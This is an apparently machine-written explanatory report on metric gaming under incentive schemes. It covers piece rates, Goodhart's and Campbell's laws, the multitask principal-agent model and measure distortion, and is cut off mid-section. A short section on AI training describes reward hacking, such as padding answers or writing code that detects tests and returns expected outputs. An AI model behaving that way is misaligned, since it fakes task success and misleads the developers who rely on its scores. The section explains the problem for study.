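# Metric gaming and the neglect of unmeasured work under incentive schemes

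## What it means to reward a measure, and the forms that gaming takes

Metric gaming means raising a rewarded number in ways that do not serve the purpose it was chosen for. It can occur wherever pay, funding or some other reward depends on a recorded quantity. Suppose the owner of a shirt workshop pays each sewer £2 per finished shirt, and nobody inspects the seams. A careful shirt takes half an hour and a careless one takes twenty minutes, so in an eight-hour day a sewer can earn £32 by working carefully or £48 by hurrying.

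Suppose the owner of a shirt workshop pays sewers by the number of shirts they finish. Economists call the owner the *principal*, the party that sets a reward, and each sewer an *agent*, a party whose behaviour the principal hopes to steer with it. An agent can also be an organisation, such as a hospital, or an AI system. The count of finished shirts is the *performance measure*, the recorded quantity on which the reward depends. The owner also values sewing strong seams and helping newcomers, but the count includes neither, so these are *unmeasured activity*. Some sewers will do a good deal of this work anyway because they take pride in it or like their colleagues. This willingness to do some work without extra pay is *intrinsic motivation*, and it is one reason a badly designed scheme may do less damage than one would expect from the pay incentives alone.

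Whether hurrying hurts the owner depends on how much careful and careless shirts are worth to him, which isn't part of the pay scheme. Suppose a careful shirt is worth £5 to the owner before wages. Sixteen of them leave £48 after the sewer's pay. If a careless shirt is worth £3, the owner pays more in wages for twenty-four of them and is left with only £24. If a careless shirt is worth £4.50, the twenty-four leave £60, and the owner is better off than with careful work. The break-even value is £4. People usually introduce piece rates because they want more pieces, and an agent who responds by making more of them is often doing what the principal intended.

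### Why it matters that the price is fixed

The £2 is a *fixed price*, meaning a rate of reward per unit of a measure, set in advance by the principal, that does not change when the agent's response alters what a unit is worth. Market prices do respond to such changes, though imperfectly. If the sewer sold shirts from a stall, customers who had found loose seams would offer less the following week, though they could not mark down defects they had not seen. A glut of shirts would also lower the price, even if every seam held. The piece rate stays at £2 until the owner revises it. A hospital tariff, the set sum that a health service pays for each patient treated for a given condition, also stays the same until it is revised, however many such patients the hospitals report. So does the weight that AI developers attach to one component of a training score.

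Factories in a scheme for cutting greenhouse gases faced both kinds of price. From 2005, companies could earn carbon credits by destroying polluting gases, at a rate that depended on how much damage each gas does. One of the highest rates was for HFC-23, a by-product of making a common refrigerant, and companies began to make more of the refrigerant to have more HFC-23 to destroy. The market price of the refrigerant fell as output rose, but the credit rate for HFC-23 did not, and the incentive remained until the European Union suspended these credits in 2013.

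### Four ways to raise the number

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, define gaming as an agent's self-interested exploitation of an incentive scheme "to the detriment of the objectives of the incentive designer". Because some gaming merely wastes the principal's money, this report uses the term slightly more broadly, to mean raising one's reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the principal's aim. Ederer, Holden and Meyer list three forms of gaming, without claiming that the list is complete, and outright falsification is a fourth.

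- *Effort substitution* is moving effort from unrewarded or poorly rewarded activities to better rewarded ones. Staff at an employment office whose managers rate them on the number of cases handled hold quick interviews that lead to poor placements.
- *Reclassification* exploits the rules by which cases fall into categories. Police officers under pressure to bring serious crime down record an offence under a less serious heading.
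- *Timing* moves an activity to the date at which it pays best. A salesperson just short of a yearly quota talks a customer into signing in December instead of January.
- *Falsification* is a false record. The sewer makes twenty-four shirts and writes down thirty.

Ederer and colleagues cite evidence of the first form from a British public employment agency and from higher education, of the second from the National Health Service, and of the third from salespeople, software vendors and airlines.

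Effort substitution does not require dishonesty. The sewer who hurries breaks no rule and hides nothing, and she may not think of her pace as a response to the scheme. The owner does not necessarily lose by it, as the £4.50 shirts show, so effort substitution counts as gaming only where it fails to serve the principal's aim. In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled when a principal should expect paid work to crowd out unpaid work, and most later theory starts from their model.

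Reclassification and timing fall between hurrying and lying. The December contract is real. A doctor who looks harder for a condition that carries a higher tariff may well find it, and the record is then true. Recording the condition without looking is falsification, but an outsider can have trouble telling the two apart.

Some behaviour fits none of the four forms neatly. Ederer and colleagues describe how American law schools respond to the rankings published by the magazine *U.S. News*. Some schools cut the number of full-time students to raise the median test scores of those who remain. Others create make-work jobs for their own graduates, which raises the employment figure. Those graduates do have jobs, so nobody has falsified anything and no case has changed category, but the school has paid for work that nobody needed. Hospitals whose results appear on public report cards can improve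 them by avoiding sick patients. One can call this effort substitution, from the sick to the healthy, but that label understates the consequences for patients who get no treatment.

Gaming gets worse when the agent knows things about the work that the principal does not. Someone paid to sew, for example, knows which seams a customer will never look at. Ederer and colleagues point out that such an agent is harder to predict and so harder to deter, and they therefore ask whether a principal can gain by leaving the exact weights of a scheme uncertain.

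### Where the well-known sayings come from

Management scholars were complaining about the side effects of performance measures by 1956. The formulations people now quote date mostly from the 1970s and began as remarks about rather different things.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell wanted governments to test social programmes much as scientists test hypotheses, and he worried about the statistics such tests would rely on. In a paper of the mid-1970s (versions of the idea go back to 1969), he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to distort the activities it was meant to monitor. This is Campbell's law, and it combines two claims, that the indicator becomes less accurate and that the activity it measures gets worse.

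Campbell's police example shows how gaming can corrupt both a measure and the work it tracks. Some American cities judged their police departments by the clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that the police solve. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a complaint until they had solved the case, which made the rate misleading. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to many other unsolved burglaries, which undermined justice. Jerome Skolnick, whose research Campbell drew on, believed that many of these confessions were false.

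Campbell took his evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal. He also pointed to indicators that seemed to hold up fairly well, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to find out why.

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, was writing about a narrower problem, control of the money supply. Around 1970 he and his colleagues had estimated an apparently stable relation between the money that people and firms hold, their incomes, and interest rates. In 1971 the British authorities dropped direct limits on bank lending and planned to control the money supply through interest rates instead, relying partly on that relation. A Bank of England paper, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, compares the equations' forecasts with what followed. Narrow money stayed roughly in line with the forecasts, but broad money, measured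 as M3, grew persistently faster than predicted. The paper traces this to changes in how the banks behaved under the new system. They were now competing hard for deposits, and the higher interest they paid increased M3 for reasons largely unrelated to how much anyone planned to spend.

*Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes the experience of running the new system as "troublesome and at times unhappy". The chapter reprints a paper from a Reserve Bank of Australia conference held in Sydney in July 1975. The paper introduced Goodhart's law, which states that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart had noticed that in several countries the relation that broke down most badly was the one for the measure of money the central bank had chosen to target.

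The original case differs from the shirt workshop because nobody was paying the banks by the quantity of M3. Economists had estimated a correlation under one set of rules and then relied on it under another, where it failed. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart nonetheless saw a common core, which he identified with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy changes the behaviour of the people it governs, and with it the statistical patterns that their behaviour produced. Shorter versions of the law leave out his further point that authorities that have announced a target also want to be able to report success, so they may overlook manipulation when they see it. He described the law itself as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and, unlike Lucas's argument, on no deeper analysis.

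Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a paper about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another, a problem much closer to the sewer example. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), begins by claiming that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Boettger and Greer (1994) replied to Kerr in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other. One of their examples is a police department, whose working goals may require activities such as social work. If they are right, a gap between what an organisation rewards and what it hopes for is not necessarily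 a mistake.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," in a 1997 article on audit in British universities, adapting a formulation that Keith Hoskin had published the year before. FORRT's open scholarship glossary entry, *Goodhart's Law*, notes that she was discussing examination results, where an upper-second degree reveals less about any one student the more everyone expects students to get one. Journalists had generalised Goodhart's remark well before 1997. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) credited him with showing that a statistic accurate for an observer becomes misleading once someone tries to control things with it. The column added that the Chancellor's latest target for M3 was so ludicrous that nobody would pay attention to it, and that M3 would therefore become reliable again.

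These sayings are observations, not theories. Campbell's allows for degrees (the more a measure is used, the more it is corrupted) and Goodhart's includes the qualifier "tend to", but Strathern's has no such qualification. None of them helps work out how large the harm will be in a particular case, or whether the principal would do better with no measure. They apply equally well to the shirt workshop whether a careless shirt is worth £3 or £4.50, although at £4.50 the owner should keep the scheme.

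The "cobra effect" is the best-known illustration of the idea, but among the weakest. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term in 2001 from a story about colonial Delhi, in which the British government paid a bounty for dead cobras, residents bred cobras to collect it, and the breeders released their stock when the government cancelled the payments. The Friends of Snakes Society searched for evidence in 2025 and found no contemporary record of breeding operations or prosecutions. It traced the story to an 1873 newspaper article that reported the breeding only as an allegation. The Bombay Natural History Society had investigated the same rumour in 1887 and judged it "highly improbable" that anyone was breeding cobras in confinement. The story is an anecdote and cannot serve as evidence, although the missing records do not prove that no one bred cobras for the bounty.

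In 2007 and 2008 the US Army post at Fort Benning, Georgia, paid hunters $40 for each feral pig tail, and the pig population grew. Some people reportedly bought tails from meat processors, but a detailed study found that the growth mostly had other causes. The bait that hunters put out fed the pigs, so they bred faster and more of their young survived. Hunters also preferred to shoot large males as trophies, which hardly slows a pig population because each remaining male can mate with many sows. Yet a boar's tail earned the same $40 as a sow's. This kind of mismatch between how actions affect the measure and how they affect the principal's aim is called *distortion*, and it can defeat a scheme even when nobody cheats.

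### The terms for trained AI systems

The definitions above apply even to an agent that does not care about money. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, developers have a system produce outputs, score each output automatically, and adjust the system to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is the *proxy reward*, the signal the system is trained on in place of what its designers want. For a system that writes software, it might be the share of automated tests that its code passes. There is no such test for a good letter or a good explanation, so developers often collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those judgements. The reward model's scores then serve as the proxy reward.

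*Reward misspecification* means that the proxy reward ranks some behaviours differently from the designers' real aim. For example, a reward model might score a long answer higher than a short one that is just as good. This flaw exists in the scoring before training begins. *Reward hacking* occurs when a system gains proxy reward through behaviour that does not serve the designers' aim, such as padding every answer, or writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected results without solving the problem. A misspecified reward need not lead to reward hacking, since training may never lead the system to the behaviours that the reward misranks. If it does, the proxy reward for them continues at the same rate until the developers notice and change it, much like the owner's £2.

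To find out what training on a proxy reward has achieved, experimenters use a *gold reward*, a better measure of quality that is harder to obtain and that they reserve for checking results. This is like the owner checking the seams on a few shirts, except that the gold reward is itself only a stand-in for human judgement.

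## Why paying for one task can draw effort from another

In most economic models of incentives before 1991, the agent had a single job, and the problem was how to stop them doing too little of it. In that setting, it makes sense to pay for results whenever the principal can measure them. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for Holmström and Oliver Hart's Nobel prize in economics that year, sets out the simplest case. An agent who doesn't mind risk pays the principal a fixed fee and keeps everything the work brings in. Because the agent bears the full burden of any extra effort and gets everything it produces, they choose the right amount. An agent who dislikes risk should keep less, because results depend partly on luck, but should still keep something.

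Most employees nevertheless receive a fixed wage, often from employers who have decent measures of their output. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the agent has more than one task. One of their main examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers to drop creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that the tests covered, a shift that a model with one task cannot represent.

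### The model

An agent decides how much effort to put into each task. With two tasks, the effort vector is t = (t₁, t₂). Effort brings the principal a benefit, B(t), and the agent a private cost, C(t), which covers tiredness, boredom and lost time. The cost is convex, so each extra unit of effort adds more to it than the one before.

The principal has only noisy signals of effort. In the teaching example, t₁ is effort spent on basic skills and t₂ is effort spent on higher-order thinking. The only signal is a test score, x = t₁ + ε, which doesn't depend on t₂. The term ε is luck, with mean zero and variance s².

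Pay is linear in the measure x, so the agent receives a·x + β, where a is a fixed price per unit and β is a base wage. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a reason for this assumption besides simplicity. A salesperson who gets a lump-sum bonus for meeting a monthly target has a reason to push sales into next month once this month's target is safe or out of reach. Under a linear scheme, one more sale always earns the same amount, so the salesperson gains nothing by delaying it.

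An agent who dislikes risk values uncertain pay at its average minus a charge for the uncertainty, ½·r·s²·a², where r measures the dislike. The agent's position is therefore worth

a·t₁ + β − C(t) − ½·r·s²·a²

and the principal is left with B(t) − a·t₁ − β. When we add the two together the payments cancel, and the joint surplus is

B(t) − C(t) − ½·r·s²·a².

The principal wants the price that maximizes this sum, because the principal can then use the base wage to divide the surplus in any way that keeps the agent in the job.

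The agent increases effort on each task until the cost of a little more equals the price paid for it. If C₁ and C₂ are these marginal costs, the agent chooses effort so that C₁ = a for the measured task and C₂ = 0 for the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom include intrinsic motivation by assuming that people like working up to a point. A teacher on a fixed wage, for example, will explain a difficult idea because she enjoys it, and stop when going on would be a burden. If every minute of work were unpleasant, the agent would put no effort into the unmeasured task.

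### The best price for the measured task

Whether paying for one task draws effort from another depends on C₁₂, the amount by which more work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive, as when an afternoon of drilling test questions leaves a teacher too tired to mark essays, and complements if it is negative, as when preparing the drills makes the essays easier to teach. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task gets harder as the agent does more of it.

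If the tasks are substitutes and the principal raises the price just enough to get one more small unit of t₁, the marginal cost of t₂ rises by C₁₂. The agent then cuts t₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂, which brings its marginal cost back to zero. The principal gains B₁ and loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of another unit of each task.

The extra unit also has two costs. The agent's private cost is a, since C₁ = a, and the small cut in t₂ makes no difference to this because C₂ = 0. There is also more risk. To get the unit, the principal has to raise the price by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, and the charge for risk grows by r·s²·a for each unit of price. At the best price, the net gain just covers both costs:

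B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ = a + r·s²·a·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for a gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

**a = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))**

Effort substitution can reduce the best price to zero because it appears in the numerator, whereas noise appears only in the denominator and can shrink the price but not to zero. Even with a perfect measure (s² = 0), the best price is below B₁ if the tasks are substitutes and the unmeasured one has value.

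The cross term is part of the agent's private cost. Good essays and good basic skills might each make the other more valuable to the school, but that affects the price only through B₁ and B₂. Whether paid work crowds out unpaid work depends on whether doing one makes the other more burdensome for the agent.

### A worked example

Let each unit of either task be worth 1 to the principal, let r·s² = 1, and let the private cost be

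C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + ½·t₁·t₂ − t₁ − t₂.

The last two terms are intrinsic motivation, and C₁₂ is ½. The agent's conditions are t₁ + ½·t₂ − 1 = a and t₂ + ½·t₁ − 1 = 0, which give t₁ = (2 + 4a)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2a)/3. Each extra unit of measured effort therefore reduces unmeasured effort by half a unit. The formula gives a best price of (1 − ½)/(1 + ¾), or about 0.29. If the tasks did not interact, it would be 0.5.

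| Price | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Value to principal | Private cost | Cost of risk | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed wage) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.29 | 1.05 | 0.48 | 1.52 | −0.61 | 0.04 | 2.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | −0.50 | 0.13 | 2.04 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

(Figures are rounded. A negative private cost means that the agent, on balance, enjoys the job.)

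The best price for the task adds only 0.10 to what a fixed wage achieves, while paying the task's full value of 1 achieves 0.50 less than the fixed wage. Any price above about 0.57 is worse than the fixed wage alone.

The value of the work done is highest in the last row, so a principal who looked only at output would think the full price was working well. The losses appear in the columns for private cost and risk. The full price makes the job less pleasant and the pay less certain, and the principal has to make up for both in the base wage. Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. Even with no noise, the best price would be 0.5, and the full price would do exactly as well as a fixed wage.

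If the unmeasured task is worth 2 per unit instead of 1, the numerator is zero and a fixed wage is best. If it is worth more than 2, the formula gives a negative price, which amounts to fining the agent for measured output. That rarely makes sense in practice, because an agent can usually lower a measured result without effort and would do so to avoid the fine. The best practical price is then zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

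### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate a stronger result, their Proposition 1, with a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but can't measure care, which includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. According to Proposition 1, the best linear contract pays a fixed wage with no reward for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. In the one-task theory, such a contractor should keep the entire return.

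The proof compares three kinds of contract.

- **A fixed wage.** The contractor works for as long as the work is agreeable. He doesn't care how he divides this effort between punctuality and care, so he goes along with whatever division the homeowner asks for. The homeowner gets the best possible split of that effort, and nobody bears any risk.
- **A bonus for punctuality, however small.** An hour moved from care to punctuality now earns the contractor something and costs him nothing, so he moves every hour. Care drops to zero and the renovation is worthless. He may also work longer than he would like, which only adds to the cost.
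- **A penalty for punctuality.** All the effort goes into care. The homeowner could have asked for that under the fixed wage.

The result needs three assumptions. Punctuality and care must be perfect substitutes, so that only the contractor's total effort matters to him. He must be willing to do some work without extra pay. And care must be essential, in the sense that the job is worth nothing without it. The contractor must also be unable to simply keep the full value of the work, which is how the one-task theory solves the problem. Here that value is a finished house, which belongs to the homeowner and which no court can price. (George Baker reached a related conclusion at about the same time for measures that are themselves distorted.)

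Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that contracts for home remodelling rarely reward timely completion, even though delays are common and disruptive. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality. This fits the model, but Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention another explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design and each change would void a deadline clause.

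### Where the argument fails

If the tasks are complements, the argument favors strong pay for the measured task instead of weak pay. Changing the interaction term C₁₂ in the example from ½ to −½ raises the best price from 0.29 to 0.86. At that price, the agent puts 2.57 units of effort into the unmeasured task, compared with 2.00 under a fixed wage. If good drilling improved essay teaching, a school should pay for test scores and expect essays to improve too.

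The argument also fails if the agent would never have done the unmeasured work. Without the two intrinsic-motivation terms in the original cost function, the agent does nothing on a fixed wage and none of the unmeasured task at any positive price, so there is no effort for the incentive to draw away. The best price is then 0.5, as it would be if the second task didn't exist. The formula's answer of 0.29 doesn't apply, because the formula assumes that the agent does some of both tasks. A principal should therefore be most careful when setting incentives for people who already do valuable work without being paid for it.

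In the shirt workshop, the unmeasured task is useful but not essential. The sewer who hurries gives up careful work entirely, as the contractor does, but at £4.50, a careless shirt still makes the owner better off than before. A fixed wage is better for the principal only if the principal would lose more from the neglected task than the extra paid work brings in.

Each of these cases depends on a fact about the particular job that the model doesn't supply. Experiments can test whether effort shifts as the model predicts, but a principal still has to find out how the tasks interact and how much unpaid work could be lost.

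### Measuring the neglected task badly

An employer can protect an unmeasured task by paying less for results on the measured one, or by measuring the unmeasured task too, even if only roughly. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* recommends that pay plans should reward every dimension of performance, since employees will otherwise ignore the unrewarded ones.

In the worked example, suppose the principal finds a signal for the second task with four times the noise of the test score. The best prices become 0.33 for the first task and 0.17 for the second, and the surplus rises from 2.10 to 2.17. The price on the first task goes up even though its own measure hasn't changed, because the principal now has less reason to fear that paying for it will draw effort from the second.

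When two tasks are perfect substitutes, they must be paid at the same rate if both are to get any attention, since otherwise all the effort goes to the better-paid one. A poor measure of quality therefore limits the reward for quantity too. The model also leaves out some practical problems. IZA World of Labor warns that employees may not understand a scheme with many measures, that choosing the weights takes work, and that subjective ratings of hard-to-measure tasks take up a lot of management time.

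### Splitting the tasks between people

If one person does only the measured task, strong incentives for it can't draw that person away from anything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom examine this with two identical workers and many small tasks that the employer can divide freely. They find that the employer should never make both workers responsible for the same task. Paying someone for a result exposes them to the luck in it, and paying two people for the same result exposes both to that luck without getting any more work done.

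They also find that one worker should get all the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other all those that are hardest to measure. The worker with the easily measured tasks gets stronger incentives and works harder. In a school, this might mean that one teacher covers basic skills and is held accountable for test results, while another teaches reasoning and writing without being judged on test results. Holmström notes that the economist Derek Neal has promoted greater specialisation in schools on these grounds.

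An example shows how much this depends on the assumption that only total effort matters. Suppose the private cost is ½(t₁ + t₂)² − (t₁ + t₂), a unit of either task is worth 1 as before, and all the work is worthless unless somebody does some of the unmeasured task. Two workers who each do both tasks on a fixed wage produce a surplus of 3.00. If one does only the measured task, at a price of 0.5 per unit, and the other does only the unmeasured task on a fixed wage, the surplus is 3.25.

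In the original example, separating the tasks reduces what the workers produce. Two specialists again produce 3.25, while two workers who each do both tasks at the price of 0.29 produce 4.19. Under the original cost function, a mixed job is more pleasant than the same amount of work on a single task, and specialists lose that benefit.

Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", since real employers can't group tasks at will. For example, the worker who sews a shirt controls both the quality of the seams and the speed of the sewing, so an employer can't assign the two to different people.

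Later theory has also found reasons to keep tasks together. Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, uses a different model in which the principal prefers to give one agent several tasks when those tasks are substitutes, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend separating them in that case. *Strategic Shirking* (DeVaro and Gürtler, 2016) considers workers who do too much of the tasks they like and too little of the ones they dislike, hoping to influence their next assignment. A firm removes that incentive by committing to mixed jobs in future. Splitting up jobs therefore helps in some workplaces, but the sign of C₁₂ is not enough to identify them.

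### Restricting what else the agent can do

An employer can also encourage a task by forbidding alternatives to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom model an employee who has private business to attend to during working hours. The employer can ban an activity but can't limit the time spent on it, much as an office might find it easier to forbid personal phone calls than to ration them.

Suppose a consultant's time is worth £30 an hour to her firm, and that successive hours of private work each day would earn her £40, £32, £24, £16 and £8. If the firm pays her a commission of £10 for each hour's worth of results, she does four hours of private work and earns £112. Those hours would have been worth £120 to the firm, so banning private work makes sense. If the commission is £20, she stops after three hours. She earns £96, and the time would have been worth only £90 to the firm. The firm should then allow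 private work, since the permission is worth more to her than it costs the firm, and she will accept a lower base wage in return.

Employees with strong incentives therefore tend to get more freedom, while those with weak incentives face more rules. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a salesperson on commission can usually run personal errands during the day while a bureaucrat on a fixed wage can't. On this view, red tape is partly a sensible response to work that nobody can measure well. Whether to ban an activity also depends less on its total value than on how much time it would take up. An employer can be right to ban even a very profitable sideline if the employee would spend far too long on it.

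### Changing who owns the assets

Some of the most important unmeasured work maintains the value of assets, such as a machine or a firm's reputation with its customers. Accountants struggle to measure changes in the value of such assets, so an employer can't easily pay a worker for maintaining them. The employer can instead give the worker ownership of the asset.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee uses assets that belong to the firm. Strong pay for output would lead the employee to neglect those assets, so the best contract is a fixed wage. An independent contractor owns the assets and therefore gains from maintaining them. The contractor may spend too much time on them and too little on output, so the firm should tie a contractor's pay more closely to output than an employee's. However, the contractor bears the risk of the assets losing value. Contracting is better than employment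 when that risk is small, when the contractor doesn't mind it much, and when output is easy to measure.

They cite two pieces of evidence. Fast-food franchisees at the time kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein had found that the difficulty of measuring each person's sales was the best predictor of whether an electronics firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives.

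This evidence is suggestive, but Holmstrom and Milgrom knew of it when they built the model, so it tests the model less strongly than a new prediction would. They also offer two explanations for the sales forces, ownership of customer goodwill and the employer's power to stop employees selling other manufacturers' products, and the findings don't distinguish between them.

### Holmström's later view

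By 2016 Holmström had come to see pay for performance as only one of a firm's tools, and often a poor one. His lecture begins with his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he proposed that factories compete for investment funds in something like a market. He now regards attempts to bring the market inside the firm as "generally misguided". He argues that firms do best when they combine weak financial incentives with rules, careful job design and the prospect of promotion, and choose all of these together. Someone on a fixed wage may still work hard to impress a boss.

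Promotion can also cause effort substitution, though, because some achievements are easier for a boss to see than others, and employees who want to be promoted will favour the visible ones. Holmström suggests that firms sometimes tie pay and promotion to seniority partly to weaken career incentives that have become too strong.

Performance pay may be rare for reasons that have little to do with unmeasured work. *Performance Incentives with Multiple Instruments* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2025) models firms that can reward success with promotions and perks as well as money. In the model, a firm that wants more effort always relies more heavily on promotions and perks, while the best cash bonus may go up or down. This could also produce the pattern of fixed wages and career ladders, so the pattern alone is not strong evidence for the multitask model.

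Holmström also addresses Canice Prendergast's observation that incentives are often stronger in riskier settings, whereas the formula makes them weaker as s² rises. He answers that the formula deals with errors in measurement, which differ from uncertainty about which action will pay off. Under that kind of uncertainty, a principal may want strong incentives so that the agent responds to changing conditions. Holmström says a version of the multitask model can accommodate this.

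He thinks strong piece rates can succeed, and cites Safelite, which replaces car windscreens, and Lincoln Electric, which makes welding equipment. Both firms had to change other parts of their organisation at the same time to avoid the problems the model describes.

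## When the measure itself is distorted or can be manipulated

In the teaching example, a higher test score at least meant the teacher had put more effort into basic skills. Agents can also raise many measures through actions worth nothing to the principal. Sears, the American retailer, used to pay its car-repair mechanics based on the profits from repairs customers authorised. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, recount that mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs their cars didn't need. California officials prepared to close the company's repair business in the state, and Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

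A mechanic on commission earns as much for a useless repair as for a useful one, and so may sell unnecessary repairs without neglecting any other task. The economist George Baker modelled this kind of distortion in 1992 and later gave it a geometric form.

### Distortion as an angle

Suppose a mechanic chooses an amount of necessary repair work, a₁, and of unnecessary repair work, a₂. (The letter a now stands for actions, and b for the price.) The list f = (f₁, f₂) gives the value to the principal of one unit of each action, and g = (g₁, g₂) gives the amount by which one unit of each raises the measure. The total value is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and the measure is g·a = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂. The mechanic's private cost is ½|a|², or ½(a₁² + a₂²), so doing more of one action doesn't make the other harder. The model leaves out luck in the measure and intrinsic motivation to isolate the effect of distortion.

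If the principal pays b per unit of the measure, the mechanic chooses a = b·g, which means doing each action in proportion to its effect on the measure. The surplus is then

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²

and the price that maximizes it is

**b = f·g / |g|²**

which gives a surplus of (f·g)²/(2|g|²). A principal who could pay for value directly would get a = f and a surplus of ½|f|². Dividing one surplus by the other gives the share of the attainable surplus that the measure can deliver:

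**(f·g)² / (|f|²|g|²) = cos²θ**

where θ is the angle between f and g. If the two point in the same direction, the principal loses nothing. If they are at right angles, the measure is useless. The length of g makes no difference, because a principal whose measure moves twice as much can simply halve the price.

For the mechanic, let f = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1), so that half of the measure's movement comes from a worthless action. The angle is 45 degrees, the best price is 0.5, and half of the attainable surplus is lost. At that price the mechanic does half a unit of each kind of repair, producing a value of 0.5 at a cost of 0.25. Half of the loss is the cost of the useless repairs, and the other half comes from necessary repairs that the mechanic doesn't do because the price is low. Raising the price to 1 would bring the necessary repairs to the right level, but the mechanic would also do a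 full unit of useless ones, and the surplus would be zero.

This example favors the commission in two ways. First, it treats an unnecessary repair as harmless, whereas Baker, Gibbons and Murphy think the long-run damage to Sears's reputation was plausibly much larger than the short-run profit. If a unit of unnecessary work does half as much harm as a unit of necessary work does good, the best price falls to 0.25 and the surplus to an eighth of what necessary repairs alone could produce. If it does as much harm as good, the best price is zero. Second, the example assumes that unnecessary repairs take as much effort as necessary ones. If they take only a quarter as much, the best price is 0.2 and the principal gets a fifth of the attainable surplus, even if customers aren't harmed.

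Baker's 1992 model has a single action, whose effect on the measure changes from day to day. Only the worker knows what kind of day it is. Suppose that the measure doesn't respond to work on half of all days and responds twice as strongly as it should on the other half. The measure is right on average, but the best price is again half the value of the work, and half the surplus is again lost, because the worker does the right amount on the responsive days and nothing on the others. The geometry is the same as before if work on each kind of day is treated as a separate action.

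Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises a measure by two parameters, its distortion and its risk. Adding luck to the example shows how they combine. If r is the agent's dislike of risk and s² the variance of the luck in the measure, as in the multitask formula, the share of the surplus that the measure can deliver becomes

cos²θ × |g|² / (|g|² + r·s²).

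A principal may therefore do better with a distorted measure than with a noisy one. A company's share price, for example, may reflect lost reputation as well as this year's repairs, but no single mechanic has much effect on it. An undistorted measure with g = (1, 0) and r·s² = 3 yields a quarter of the attainable surplus, while the distorted but noiseless commission yields half.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

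Employers often choose a measure by looking through past records for a number that has risen and fallen with good performance. Suppose the mechanics start on a fixed wage, and each does between 10 and 30 necessary repairs a month and no unnecessary ones, since they gain nothing from those. Repair revenue is then perfectly correlated with useful work. But the angle between f and g is still 45 degrees, because it depends on everything a mechanic could do to raise revenue, including things the mechanics have no reason to do until they are paid a commission, such as unnecessary repairs.

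An employer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good measure because it correlates only weakly with the value of an employee's work. That value may swing with the weather or the economy while the measure stays steady. The measure is still a good basis for pay if the employee's actions affect both in the same proportions.

As with Goodhart's money supply figures, past data can't show whether a measure will stay reliable once the incentives change. It is more informative to list the easiest ways to raise the measure and ask how much each would benefit the principal. A small trial can also help, provided someone checks the results without relying on the measure.

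### Thresholds and deadlines

So far, each extra unit of the measure has earned the same amount. Many schemes instead pay a lump sum for reaching a target by a certain date, which makes some units worth far more than others.

Suppose a firm pays a division manager £20,000 if annual profit reaches £10 million. In December, one manager's division stands at £9.9 million. She can bring £200,000 of profit forward from January by shipping orders early, but this costs the firm an extra £30,000 in overtime and discounts. If she does, she earns the bonus and the firm is £30,000 worse off, not counting the bonus.

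Another manager's division stands at £7 million, and rearranging shipments can't get it to the target. He gains nothing from further effort this year. Like the salesperson whose monthly target is out of reach, he does better by delaying orders until January and paying next year's bills early. He may also be tempted to gamble on a project with a one-in-ten chance of making £3 million and a nine-in-ten chance of losing £1 million. The project loses £600,000 on average, but it gives him an expected bonus of £2,000.

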